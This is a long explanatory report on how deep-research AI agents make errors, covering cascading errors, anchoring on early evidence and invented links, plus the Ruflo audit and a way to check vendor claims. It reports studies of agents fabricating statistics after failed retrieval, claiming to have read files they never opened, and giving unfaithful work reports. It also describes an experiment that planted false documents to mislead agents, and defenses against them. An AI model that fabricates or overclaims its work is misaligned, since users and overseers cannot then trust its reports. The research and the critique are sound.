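Zhan and colleagues traced these chains of errors in the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents, the three that showed enough of their work. They linked two errors if the earlier one implied the later one, or if the agent planned a step based on the earlier one. They then divided each run into thirds. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that set off others occurred in the first third. The Salesforce agent made fewer errors that set off others early on, and over 40% of its errors occurred in the last third.

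If the triggers were spread evenly, a third would fall in the first part, so 57% is a clear excess. Some excess is expected, because an early error has more later steps to affect. The links are also inferred from the content of the claims, so they do not prove that the agent would have avoided the later error without the earlier one.

Propagation affected only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps in the results, but research runs are long. The 20 runs that the specialists checked by hand averaged about 155 actions. At that length, Gemini's rate of 1.1% would mean one or two affected steps per run. If one of them is the step that decides which products to compare, the whole recommendation is unsound.

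Such chains of errors also appear in tests of other kinds of research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested eight models on 100 research tasks and recorded 190 cases of cascading errors, with 14 to 36 per model. It also recorded 312 cases of invented methods or citations.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September session in which a researcher used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, to work on a paper. The model misdescribed what one of the project's scripts did and said the paper lacked a component that it actually contained. It also ranked the objections a hostile reviewer might raise, based on a description of the experiment that it had never checked. In the same session, it produced accurate tables from the result files, and it stated the false claims as confidently as the measured numbers. The researcher noticed the problem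 only because parts of the account were inconsistent. This is one session, chosen because it went wrong, but it shows why correct figures in a report are weak evidence for the claims beside them.

### Early and repeated evidence

Agents also neglect evidence that they have already found. DeepHalluBench measures this by sorting the retrieved passages into groups on the same topic and ranking the groups by their relevance to the question. A group counts as used if at least one of its passages supports a claim that passed the check. Each ignored group c receives a penalty

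$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c},$$

where S is the number of passages in the group, R is its rank, with 1 the most relevant, and N is the number of less relevant groups that the agent did use. Ignoring a group of three passages that ranks second, while using ten less relevant groups, costs 3 × 10 / 2 = 15 points. Ignoring a group of the same size that ranks twentieth, while using one less relevant group, costs 0.15. The final score divides the total by an estimate of the worst possible total. It ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce's agent to 0.48 for Grok's. Salesforce's low score may only mean that its agent retrieved less, which left it less to overlook.

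The agents relied heavily on what they found first. They used far fewer passages late in a run, and they tended to neglect more evidence even when later searches returned more relevant pages. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Anchor Effect" and suggest that an agent may ignore better evidence once early findings have filled its working context, the text the model can consider at one time.

The agents also favored information that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, they ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones, and each of the six agents ignored a larger share of the small ones. The counting rule may explain part of this gap, because a group counts as used if it contains at least one useful passage, and a large group has more chances to contain one.

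When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, both preferences stayed about the same. This suggests that the preferences come more from how the agent works than from the model, although the comparison covered one agent and 20 questions.

Repetition is often a fair sign that something is true, but it misleads when a product has changed. Obsidian dropped its "Use dark mode" command in October 2025 and noted the change in a line of its changelog, while older tutorials could go on describing the command for years. An agent that prefers early and repeated evidence would rely on the tutorials. The OPPO team's *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* describes a related failure. The agent OpenManus had to review recent research on how genes move between species, with the emphasis on 2016 to 2025, but most of the studies it cited were from 2015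 or earlier.

### Filling the gaps after a failed step

The OPPO study is also the main source on what agents do when they cannot find what they need. One of its two parts, FINDER, is a set of 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, with 419 checklist items that the reports should satisfy. Experts wrote the tasks by adding detailed requirements to shorter questions from an existing benchmark. The agents met between 45% and 72% of the checklist items.

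DEFT, the second part, is a list of 14 failure types. Five language models described what had gone wrong in the roughly 1,000 reports, and the team merged their descriptions into 51 concepts. The team then reduced these to the 14 types over three more rounds, in which human experts annotated samples and settled disagreements. About 28% of the failures were in reasoning, 33% in retrieval and 39% in writing the report.

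The most common type of failure was "strategic content fabrication", which the study defines as producing "plausible but unfounded academic or empirical constructs", such as methods, data or case stories, that give a false impression of rigor. It made up 18.95% of the failures found, not of the reports or the statements in them. "Strategic" implies an intention to deceive, which one cannot establish by reading the finished reports.

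The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* gives an example from the study. One report stated that an investment fund had earned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years. Figures that specific are not public, so the agent probably made the number up.

In another case, Perplexity's agent was asked to review 20 years of research on chemicals that protect carbon steel from corrosion, using statistics from scholarly databases. It planned 13 goals and 11 chapters, then found that it could not access the databases. It kept the plan and filled each chapter with material it made up. The report looked complete, but its statistics were not based on any data. Across the study, reports with too little outside information also tended to contain more fabrication.

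The tasks may have encouraged the agent to invent content. One asked for a research paper of at least 6,000 words with a methodology, results and at least 30 references, although the agent had no experiment to report. A buyer can create similar pressure by asking for a table that compares eight products on 15 features, which has 120 cells to fill. If the agent finds evidence for only 90, it should enter "not found" in the other 30. The buyer can encourage this by saying in the request that "not found" is an acceptable entry.

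DEFT's percentages are based largely on language models' judgments. In a check on two agents, the models' classifications agreed well with those of human experts. But agreement on how to classify an error does not show that the error was real. For example, the error the study reported over Obsidian Bases was a false alarm.

### Current agents and unreported gaps

Filling a gap does less harm if the agent admits the gap was there, but a test of current coding agents suggests that they often don't. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results of OverclaimBench, which tested 12 agents in five settings, including a security audit and a check before a software release. The benchmark gives each agent a collection of files to review and compares its final report with the record of which files it opened.

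The agent left some files unopened in two thirds of the runs. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and the agent missed them almost twice as often in runs where it made such false claims as in runs where it opened every file. Letting the agent delegate parts of the job to helper agents increased the number of files read but did not make the reports more honest.

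The full paper, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), describes individual runs of the security audit of 100 files with four planted defects. In one run, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 files, claimed to have done more than it had, and found none of the defects. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, opened all 100 files and found all four defects. These runs were chosen as clear illustrations, so they do not show which model is better overall.

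Similar problems occur in everyday work. Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between programmers and coding agents in which the agent had admitted to a false or unsupported report. The agents most often overstated their success, but they also misreported observations and credited evidence to the wrong source. Dealing with a false report took the user 4.3 further messages on average. The sample excludes false reports that nobody noticed, which may well do more damage.

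Both studies concern work on code, and research agents may behave differently on the web. But if an agent opens the help pages of only three of eight scheduling programs and reports that it compared all eight, the buyer has no reason to suspect that the other five verdicts are based on search snippets or the model's memory.

### Writing from a list of sourced facts

One remedy is to change how the agent writes. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) presents an audit, ClaimProbe, and a report writer, ClaimWriter. ClaimProbe splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures how many claims are hallucinated, how many cite the wrong source, how well the report handles citations overall, and how many of the necessary facts it includes.

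Graders usually score deep-research reports against a rubric, a list of qualities that a good report should have. In the audit, Wu found that strong systems could leave out key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stayed the same. A buyer who depends on one particular sentence therefore can't rely much on a high benchmark score.

Before drafting, ClaimWriter extracts individual facts from the sources and links each one to the page it came from. It then assigns the facts to an outline based on the user's question and drafts each section from the facts assigned to it. For Timbrel, these facts might include "Timbrel Teams syncs both ways with Outlook", linked to the price page, and "two-way sync for the standard edition is planned for spring", linked to the roadmap. When the model drafts from both entries, it is less likely to confuse the two editions or describe a planned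 feature as a working one.

Wu replaced only the writer in three existing deep-research systems with ClaimWriter. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the reports included 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts, while their overall quality stayed about the same. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that many errors enter during the writing, after the agent has the right material. In *EviReport*, Liu, Li and colleagues propose a similar method that organizes evidence into small traceable units before the writing begins.

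The links also help when a source changes, because ClaimWriter can revise only the affected passages. In Wu's comparison, it carried changed facts into the report more reliably than other update methods, and at a lower cost. If Timbrel released its two-way sync in spring, a buyer could update just that claim.

ClaimWriter cannot fix errors made before the writing starts. If the agent never searched for two-way sync, or the help page failed to load, the list of facts will be missing the relevant entry. ClaimProbe checks claims only against the retrieved evidence, so it would pass a false statement that ClaimWriter had copied correctly from Timbrel's website.

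## When a product's own pages, or other web pages, describe features that do not work

If a web page describes an unimplemented feature, a research agent can mislead the buyer even when it copies the text correctly and cites the right page.

### Plans, old pages and sales pages

Many such pages are not meant to deceive. Developers write roadmaps to announce what they plan to build, but when an agent takes a plan out of context, it can read like a description of existing features. White papers cause the same problem. The white paper for the software project rig-research describes a target design with hundreds of capabilities, so the developers added a separate page, *Implementation Status*, showing which are in use and which are only planned. The page also has a "partial" category for cases such as a memory system that runs but cannot save. An agent that opened only the white paper would miss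 these distinctions.

A launch post describes a product as of the day it was published. If Timbrel announced two-way sync in March and withdrew it in May because it duplicated appointments, the March post might well stay online unchanged.

Documentation can also be wrong from the start. The *Swarm System Documentation* for Underworld3, a scientific program, warns that an earlier version of the page cited a module of "4,484 lines" that never existed. The exact line count would have made the claim look more trustworthy to a person, and perhaps to an agent.

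The writer of a comparison page usually knows one product much better than the other. A verification date on such a page is of little use unless the reader knows what the writer verified. For example, Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, has a page comparing it with a rival called claude-flow. The page gives 27 April 2026 as the date it was last verified and claude-flow's public code repository as the basis. It describes claude-flow as a set of plugins that turns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into "a multi-agent platform". Three weeks before that date, a claude-flow user had published tests in which the agents that claude-flow created never did any work.

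### Ruflo and the April audit

Ruflo, formerly called Claude-flow, is a free add-on that is supposed to let many AI agents work together inside Claude Code. It had roughly 52,000 downloads a week in May 2026, according to *How Ruflo Turns Claude Code Into a Multi-Agent Platform*, from the newsletter alphasignalai. Ruflo gives Claude Code additional tools through MCP, a standard way of connecting an AI model to other software. Its developers advertised more than 300 of these tools in the README, the project's front page, and promised groups of agents that coordinate their work and models that learn from experience.

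A user called roman-rr examined version 3.5.51 on 4 April. *Ruflo / Claude-Flow Audit* (roman-rr, 2026) concludes that about 10 of the 300-odd tools were real. Most of the rest stored or returned data without doing the work their names implied. The audit includes inputs and outputs from several tests.

The auditor tested Ruflo's tool for "spawning", or starting, new agents by spawning five. Ruflo's records listed each one as "idle", with zero completed tasks and no result, and this never changed. A task assigned to one of them was still pending after half an hour. The agents did nothing because the tool's source code only added an entry to a list, without starting a program or contacting a language model. Ruflo did contain working code for contacting Anthropic's models, but none of the tools for agents and tasks called it. A developer who knew that all the parts existed might have thought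 the feature was nearly finished.

The auditor also tested a tool for training a classifier, a model that learns to sort inputs into categories. Given five examples labeled 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the tool reported an accuracy of 93.6%. It classified an example labeled 0 as "coder" with 90% confidence and an example labeled 1 as "coder" with 85% confidence, although "coder" was not one of the labels. The tool always returned the same three job titles in the same order, and the auditor traced the accuracy figure to a random-number function. Even without the code, a user could have suspected the figure, because a classifier's accuracy on five examples can only be a multiple of 20%.

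The third test used an agent that was supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. The auditor asked the agent to list three advantages of a certain kind of testing infrastructure. The agent replied with the word "echo" followed by the request. A tester who checked only whether the agent returned text would have passed it.

The audit also found that two advertised performance figures did not measure what they seemed to. The developers claimed that a component edited code 352 times faster than the usual method, but the "usual method" in the benchmark was a command that made the program wait for 352 milliseconds. The second figure, a count of saved tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), went up by 100 each time Ruflo reused a stored result, whatever the real saving was. The project later confirmed both findings, according to alphasignalai.

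The headline figure is less well supported than the individual tests. The auditor names 11 tools tried by hand and judges the rest by category in a scorecard, with help from the source code. The scorecard lists ten working tools. Its figure of about 290 fake ones seems to be the remainder of the 300, so it includes browser tools that the scorecard marks as untested. The scorecard has no entry for the tools that work with GitHub, where Ruflo and many other projects publish their code. The real share is given as 1% in the title and 3% in the scorecard. Eight AI agents did much of the research, which is another reason for caution because coding agents often overstate what they have checked.

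Some of Ruflo's features did work. The audit confirmed that it could store notes, search them by meaning, and save and restore sessions. One terminal command started a real Claude process with a long prompt instructing it to act as the leader of a group. Much of what the README said about searchable memory was accurate.

### The project's own audit

Ruflo's developers ran their own audit on 3 May, when the project had reached version 3.6. They used six AI agents to check the running software and recorded the outcome in ADR-093, an architecture decision record (a note in which developers explain a technical decision). According to alphasignalai, they found about 195 of about 240 tools (81%) to be real. A second record, ADR-095, listed the remaining gaps.

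The two results look irreconcilable, but they differ much less when one compares individual functions.

| Function | User's audit, 4 April | Project's audit, 3 May |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and searching notes | Works | Works |
| Keeping a list of tasks | Stub, because no agent ever picks up a task | Works |
| Reserving a task for one agent | Stub, because it only makes a record | Works |
| Spawning an agent | Only makes a record | Only makes a record |
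| Predicting with a trained model | Ignores the training data | Returns a confidence of zero |
| Asking the sandboxed agent a question | Repeats the question | Repeats the question |
| Running a stored workflow | Fails with "Workflow not found" | Fails with "Workflow not found" |

The disagreement over task lists is a matter of definition. A tool that stores a task and shows it again is a working list, but the user expected an agent to carry the task out. Both audits found that a spawned agent did nothing, so a buyer who needed several agents to work together would have reached the same decision on 3 May as on 4 April, even though the share of tools counted as real rose from 3% to 81%.

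Part of the rise may reflect repairs. The developers stopped some tools from reporting "completed" when they had done nothing, and the zero confidence in the table is less misleading than an invented 90%. It is unclear how much of the rise came from repairs and how much from counting differently, because the two audits used different lists of tools and different definitions of "real". Measured against the 300 tools in the project's own inventory, its 195 would be 65%, assuming none of the additional tools worked.

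The number of tools also varies by page. In the same May README, Ruflo's developers listed 314 tools in one place and about 210 in another, for a web version. PolicyLayer's August registry page, *Ruflo MCP server*, lists 497. Ruflo may have gained tools between May and August, but a buyer can't tell from any of these totals how many of them work.

The agreement between the two audits is also less independent than it looks. The article by alphasignalai draws on both the user's audit and the project's records, and includes a note that its findings are not independent test results. The project's developers had presumably also read the user's audit before they wrote theirs. But they listed the gaps even though they had good reason to dispute them, so the gaps were probably real.

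On a status page from early May, Ruflo's developers reported that all 1,933 automated tests of the command-line program had passed. They also listed functional tests for the tools as "pending", so the count of 300 came from an inventory and not from running each tool. The page offers a "verify" command, but this only confirms that a user's files match the ones the developers published, so an authentic copy of a stub would pass. In its examples of everyday use, the page presents the spawn command as a way to start a "long-running agent", a function that ADR-095 listed as missing, although the page does refer readers to ADR-095.

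Later in May, the README still recommended the full installation for production use, saying "everything works as documented". A table beside it described agents in Claude Code alone as "isolated" and agents in Claude Code with Ruflo as forming groups with a shared memory. The README also linked to the status page for information on what currently worked. Some of the gaps may have closed by then, but an outside developer, martianlee (2026), reached a similar view on 17 May, writing that some parts were close to ready for production while the design documents for others described more than the code did.

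Much earlier, in August 2025, someone had opened an issue on the project's tracker, Ruflo's *CRITICAL* (2025), warning that agents could "report false successes without consequences". A buyer or an agent that read only the README would have missed it.

No deep-research report is known to have repeated Ruflo's claims. But a research agent asked to find a tool that coordinates coding agents would probably find Ruflo's README, and could copy its comparison table without making a citation error.

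### How often documentation is wrong

Ruflo is an extreme case, and documentation in general seems much more accurate. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 statements in 3,602 context files, which developers write to tell coding agents about a project. Each statement named a folder or file, so a program could look for that folder or file in the code. They also checked 1,857 such statements in READMEs from the same projects.

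The program failed to find 5.3% of the paths named in context files and 12.2% of those named in READMEs. Many of these were false alarms, such as an example path or a folder on the reader's own computer. The researchers therefore examined 300 of the missing paths by hand and found that 42% of those from context files and 29% of those from READMEs were real errors. Multiplying the two shares gives the estimated error rates:

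$$5.3\% \times 0.42 \approx 2.2\%, \qquad 12.2\% \times 0.29 \approx 3.5\%.$$

About 98% of the statements in context files were therefore correct. Ghimire and Damian then used each project's history to find out where the errors came from. Of the 2,182 missing paths, 1,737 had never existed while the statement was in the file, but only 31% of those in the hand-checked sample were real errors. The other 445 had existed and later disappeared, and nearly all of the sampled ones were real errors. By this estimate, about 56% of the real errors were wrong from the start and 44% became wrong later.

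Some of the statements that were wrong from the start described folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and others described files that seem to have been invented. Statements that were correct at first but became outdated did so after a median of 20 days. Developers fixed 61% of these, mostly in the same change that moved the file, and the rest tended to stay wrong for months. The researchers could follow each statement for a median of only 1.7 months, so older documentation may contain a larger share of outdated statements.

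The same study found many more errors in statements about how a project is supposed to work. Some context files contain rules about which parts of the code may use which others. Of 184 such rules, the researchers confirmed that 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written. One file included an instruction for agents not to use a certain library because "we are actively removing it", while 132 places in the code still used it. The developers had written down the design they wanted, much as Ruflo's developers described coordinated agents that the software could not yet run.

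Statements about features probably resemble these rules more than file paths. An agent that looks for a missing folder fails at once, which gives developers a reason to correct the path. A README can name every folder correctly and still describe a stub as a finished feature. No comparable study has counted how often that happens, so the 3.5% error rate for paths in READMEs is not a reliable estimate for features.

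Even careful projects let their documentation fall behind the code. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that checks READMEs, guides and manuals for false statements each time developers change the code. Some agents compare the documentation with the project's code, and others compare it with outside facts, such as what a third-party library can do. A language model then discards doubtful alerts.

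Baek and colleagues ran the system on the latest 1,000 changes to each of six popular projects, including Linux and TensorFlow. The system found 244 real errors introduced by these changes, about four per 100 changes, and three quarters of its alerts were correct. The true number is probably higher, since nobody knows how many errors the system missed. The researchers reported 66 of the errors to the projects, whose developers had confirmed 44 and fixed 26 by the time of the paper.

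A Linux guide for programmers still gave the old name of a function after the developers had renamed it. Documentation can also omit features that work. The documentation for Spring Boot, a toolkit for building web applications, left X out of its list of services that users could log in with, although the software supported it. A research agent that relied on that list would tell a buyer that the feature was missing, and the buyer might reject a suitable product.

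### How agents handle credible but false documents

An agent that compared sources carefully might notice that a page was wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether research agents do this. They took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, devise a false conclusion for each. The model then wrote supporting documents in the style of a research paper, news article, blog or social media post, and attributed them to invented institutions of high, medium or low standing.

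The researchers kept a document only if five models with web search all agreed that it was misleading. They also checked every false conclusion themselves. This left 5,933 documents, which the researchers added to the material that the agents could find but did not publish on the web.

They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it presented the conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which had written the false documents, also graded the reports on this, and its grades matched those of human graders on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

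None of the open-source agents' reports adopted the false conclusion when there were no false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. The table gives the results for different numbers and kinds of documents.

| False documents available | Open-source agents, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| One paper from a prestigious institution | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three such papers | 61.0% | 54% |
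| Five such papers | 58.3% | 50% to 56% |
| Three papers from institutions of low standing | 46.2% | 8% |
| Three social media posts from prestigious institutions | 37.5% | 28% |

A document's appearance affected how persuasive it was, and papers were the most persuasive in every setting. Position in the search results made little difference. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion about as often when the documents came last as when they came first.

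Timing mattered most, with 40.5% of the reports adopting the conclusion when the false documents were available from the beginning and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent with more research ahead of it has more chances to find something that contradicts a false document. A report may therefore be especially likely to repeat any false claims in a vendor's brochure if the buyer gives the agent the brochure at the last minute and asks for it to be included.

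These figures don't measure how often ordinary reports are wrong, because the researchers wrote a false document for each question and made sure the agent could reach it, whereas an ordinary search might not turn one up. None of the documents was a vendor's manual or README, and the questions were not about product features. The experiment does show that a single credible document can be enough to mislead an agent. For many details of a little-known program, the vendor's page may be the only document an agent finds.

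All three models that drove the open-source agents were among the five that had classified every document as misleading when given one document at a time and told directly to check it. They often failed to recognize the same content as misleading when it was part of a long research task. A buyer may therefore get a better answer by asking separately whether one decisive claim is true than by asking for the whole report again.

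Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses on DeerFlow. In the first, they added an instruction to the user's question telling DeerFlow to treat everything as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. In the second, another agent checked each claim in the finished report. The ranges below cover the three language models.

| Defense | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
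|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37% to 57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Each defense helped, but the benefit varied greatly by model. With Intern-S1-Pro, using both was slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same material as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. A reviewer that relies on the vendor's website has the same weakness, because rereading an incorrect README will not expose the error.

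### When several pages repeat one claim

A buyer looking for other pages that confirm Ruflo's README will find them easily, but many copy Ruflo's own text. One package directory repeats the README's promise that everything works as documented. Another carries Ruflo's table of capabilities, including the coordinated agents. Someone else's copy of the code includes a different version of Ruflo's plugin list. In August, four months after the audit, PolicyLayer's *neural_train* still described the classifier tool as "Train a neural model". PolicyLayer rates the risk of letting an AI use a tool, and the entry contains no sign that anyone tested whether this tool learns anything.

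These pages agree because they all repeat the README. If it is wrong, they are wrong too, so more copies add no evidence that the feature works. Independent tests that agree are stronger evidence, because separate testers are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, expresses the difference in numbers. Suppose a tester reports that a feature works in 90% of cases where it does, and in 30% of cases where it doesn't. One favorable report then multiplies the odds that the feature works by 0.9/0.3, or 3. After n favorable reports from independent testers,

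$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 3^{\,n}.$$

If each independent report triples the odds, a buyer who starts at even odds reaches 3 to 1, or 75%, after one report and 27 to 1, or 96%, after three. If the second and third reports only copy the first, the buyer should stay at 75%, and more copies should not change that. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to others.

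Research agents are ill-suited to making this correction because they tend to favor information that many passages repeat. The false-document experiment gives mixed evidence on how much repetition influences them. The same model wrote all the documents for a question, and they all supported the same conclusion, so they were in effect one source. Extra documents made little difference to the open-source agents, but Gemini's agent adopted the false conclusion twice as often with three documents as with one, as if it had treated them as independent confirmation.

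Criticism of a product also gets copied from page to page. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *ADR-093*, a wiki entry about the project's audit, repeats the count of about 195 working tools out of 240. The only figure it adds to the account in the alphasignalai newsletter is 81%, which is 195 divided by 240. It also includes guesses about the audit's method, such as that each agent "likely" checked certain kinds of function. A research agent could cite the wiki, the newsletter and the project as three sources for a number that comes from a single audit.

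Copying can also change a claim. The user who audited Ruflo in April found 5,706 stored notes on one computer, only about 20 of them different, and reported that Ruflo added the five most relevant to each message. But alphasignalai, citing ADR-095, wrote that Ruflo adds about 5,706 notes to every message. A reader can trace this unusual number to the April audit and see that it described one person's files.

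## Checking a feature claim against its citation, the documentation and the code

A buyer who follows a citation needs to know whether the page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is right. Suppose a report says Timbrel's $8 edition has two-way Outlook sync and cites Timbrel's price page. The page may exist but list the sync only for the $18 edition. Even if it lists the sync for the $8 edition, the feature may not work. The buyer can check the first two points by opening the link and reading the page, but needs other documents, and sometimes a trial of the product, to find out whether the page is right.

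### Links to pages that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that AI systems supply with their answers. One part covered ten systems, including OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents, on 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. Another collected 168,021 links from answers that three models with web search gave to expert questions in 32 fields.

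A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers called a dead link "stale" if the archive held a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and "hallucinated" if it held none.

Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of the links were dead, and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest share of invented links, at 13.3%. It supplied about 113 links per task, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent supplied about 41 links per task and invented 3.5% of them, or one or two per report.

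Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent links more often than models that run a simpler search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the deep-research links, so this average mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented. It is likely to miss new or obscure help pages. A dead link is therefore a reason to check further, but it does not prove that the feature claim is false.

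Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a free tool a model can use to test its own links before it answers. With the tool, the share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because the website blocked automated visits. The researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser and found about 11% dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the final rates. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected.

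### Real pages that do not support the claim

A working link can still lead to the wrong evidence. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 research tasks based on published surveys of scientific literature, and distinguished "citation hallucination" from "statement hallucination".

A citation hallucination is a citation to a source that does not exist. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search tools, described a system that counts bus passengers from camera images and linked to a paper about it on ResearchGate, a website for sharing research, but the address did not exist.

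In a statement hallucination, the source is real but the statement doesn't match it. OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al." with a method for training models to query databases. The linked paper described the method, but nobody named Kulkarni had written it. Kulkarni had published a different paper on a similar subject, and Li and colleagues suspect that the model confused the two. An agent could confuse two scheduling programs in the same way, linking to one program's help page and crediting that program with a feature of the other.

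In reports collected in July 2025, about 79% of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent and 73% of those from Google's matched the linked page. The shares that didn't match, about 21% and 27%, are close to the combined share of fabricated and misattributed claims that Zhan and colleagues found in most commercial agents.

### The KPMG report

An October 2025 report by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, contained false claims about what companies' AI products could do. The report, *Total Experience*, covers how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells a tool for detecting false citations, examined it in *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026. Of the 45 citations listed there, only 5 pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 resembled a real source but had altered titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to match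 with any source.

GPTZero also checked whether the most likely source supported the claim. The table combines its two sets of verdicts for the 33 citations it could match.

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Source supports part of it | Source does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. Another led to a magazine article about the Swiss bank UBS that did not describe the AI agents KPMG said the bank used. UBS called KPMG's account "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. But 11 of the 28 altered citations led to sources that supported the claim, including a Salesforce survey that KPMG had listed under the wrong title.

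A keyword search of the sources would have missed some of the errors. KPMG cited an article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" in the article were human staff.

Checking only the citations would have missed one false feature, because the passage describing it had no footnote. KPMG described a chatbot called Sara, used by the airline Emirates, that could change passengers' flights. GPTZero found that Sara is a robot assistant, introduced in 2023, that cannot change bookings.

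GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false citations, and in many cases it had to guess which source KPMG meant, so the denials from the companies and public bodies are stronger evidence. UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had described their AI wrongly, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG then withdrew the report. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the examples, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the system and the extent of its use remain unconfirmed.

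By the time GPTZero published its findings, trade publications had repeated some of the claims, and ChatGPT and Gemini were citing the report. A research agent could therefore still pick up the claims from other pages.

### How citations affect readers

Readers seem to trust an answer more when it has citations, even bad ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some participants read AI-written answers with reference links, and others read answers without them. The questions covered subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, but not products. The links raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones.

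A smaller experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), also measured whether people looked at the citations. In it, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

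Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. "Checking" meant hovering over a citation to see its address, so even this figure overstates how often they read a source. When participants had checked an answer's random citations, they rated their trust in it at 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing the address may have been enough to cancel the trust added by a random citation, although people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check.

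The participants had little at stake, so a buyer spending a company's money may check more often than they did. But a colleague who receives the finished report may assume somebody else has already opened the links.

### The document check

A document check examines a product's documentation, release notes, issue tracker and code without running the product. The buyer can stop as soon as one step shows that the product is unsuitable.

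The buyer starts by listing the report's claims about each product, one fact per line. "Timbrel offers two-way Outlook sync and offline access for $8" becomes one line for the sync and another for offline access, each with the price. The list should include claims without citations. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check limited to citations misses these claims and doesn't detect when a cited source is outdated or disputed.

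The next step is to mark the claims that would change the decision if they were false, because few buyers have time to check everything. In the DeepFact study, experts and staff spent more than 400 hours on 944 scientific claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over several rounds.

The buyer then restates each decisive claim so that a test could disprove it. "Timbrel integrates with Outlook" is hard to disprove because almost any connection between the two programs would count. A better version is "In the current $8 edition, a change made in Outlook appears in Timbrel within five minutes, without additional software." This names the edition and describes an observable result. If the report lacks the details needed to restate a claim this way, that is a weakness in the report.

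The buyer should open the citation, read the passage around the supporting sentence, and check the date, product and edition. The buyer should also check that the important words mean the same thing on the cited page as in the report. In the KPN article, their meanings differed from those in the report.

The buyer should check the current documentation next, even if the citation looks sound. Search engines often lead to an old version of a manual, so the buyer should select the exact version on the documentation site and compare it with the price page. A feature missing from the manual may still exist, as with the login service that Spring Boot's developers left out of their documentation. Until the buyer finds better evidence, they should record the feature as "not found" rather than "false".

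Release notes show when developers added, changed or removed a feature. Issue trackers show what users say is broken, as Ruflo's did months before the audit. It helps to search them for symptoms such as "stuck" or "duplicate" as well as for the feature's name. An open issue can result from a user's mistake, and a product may have few issues because few people have tried it.

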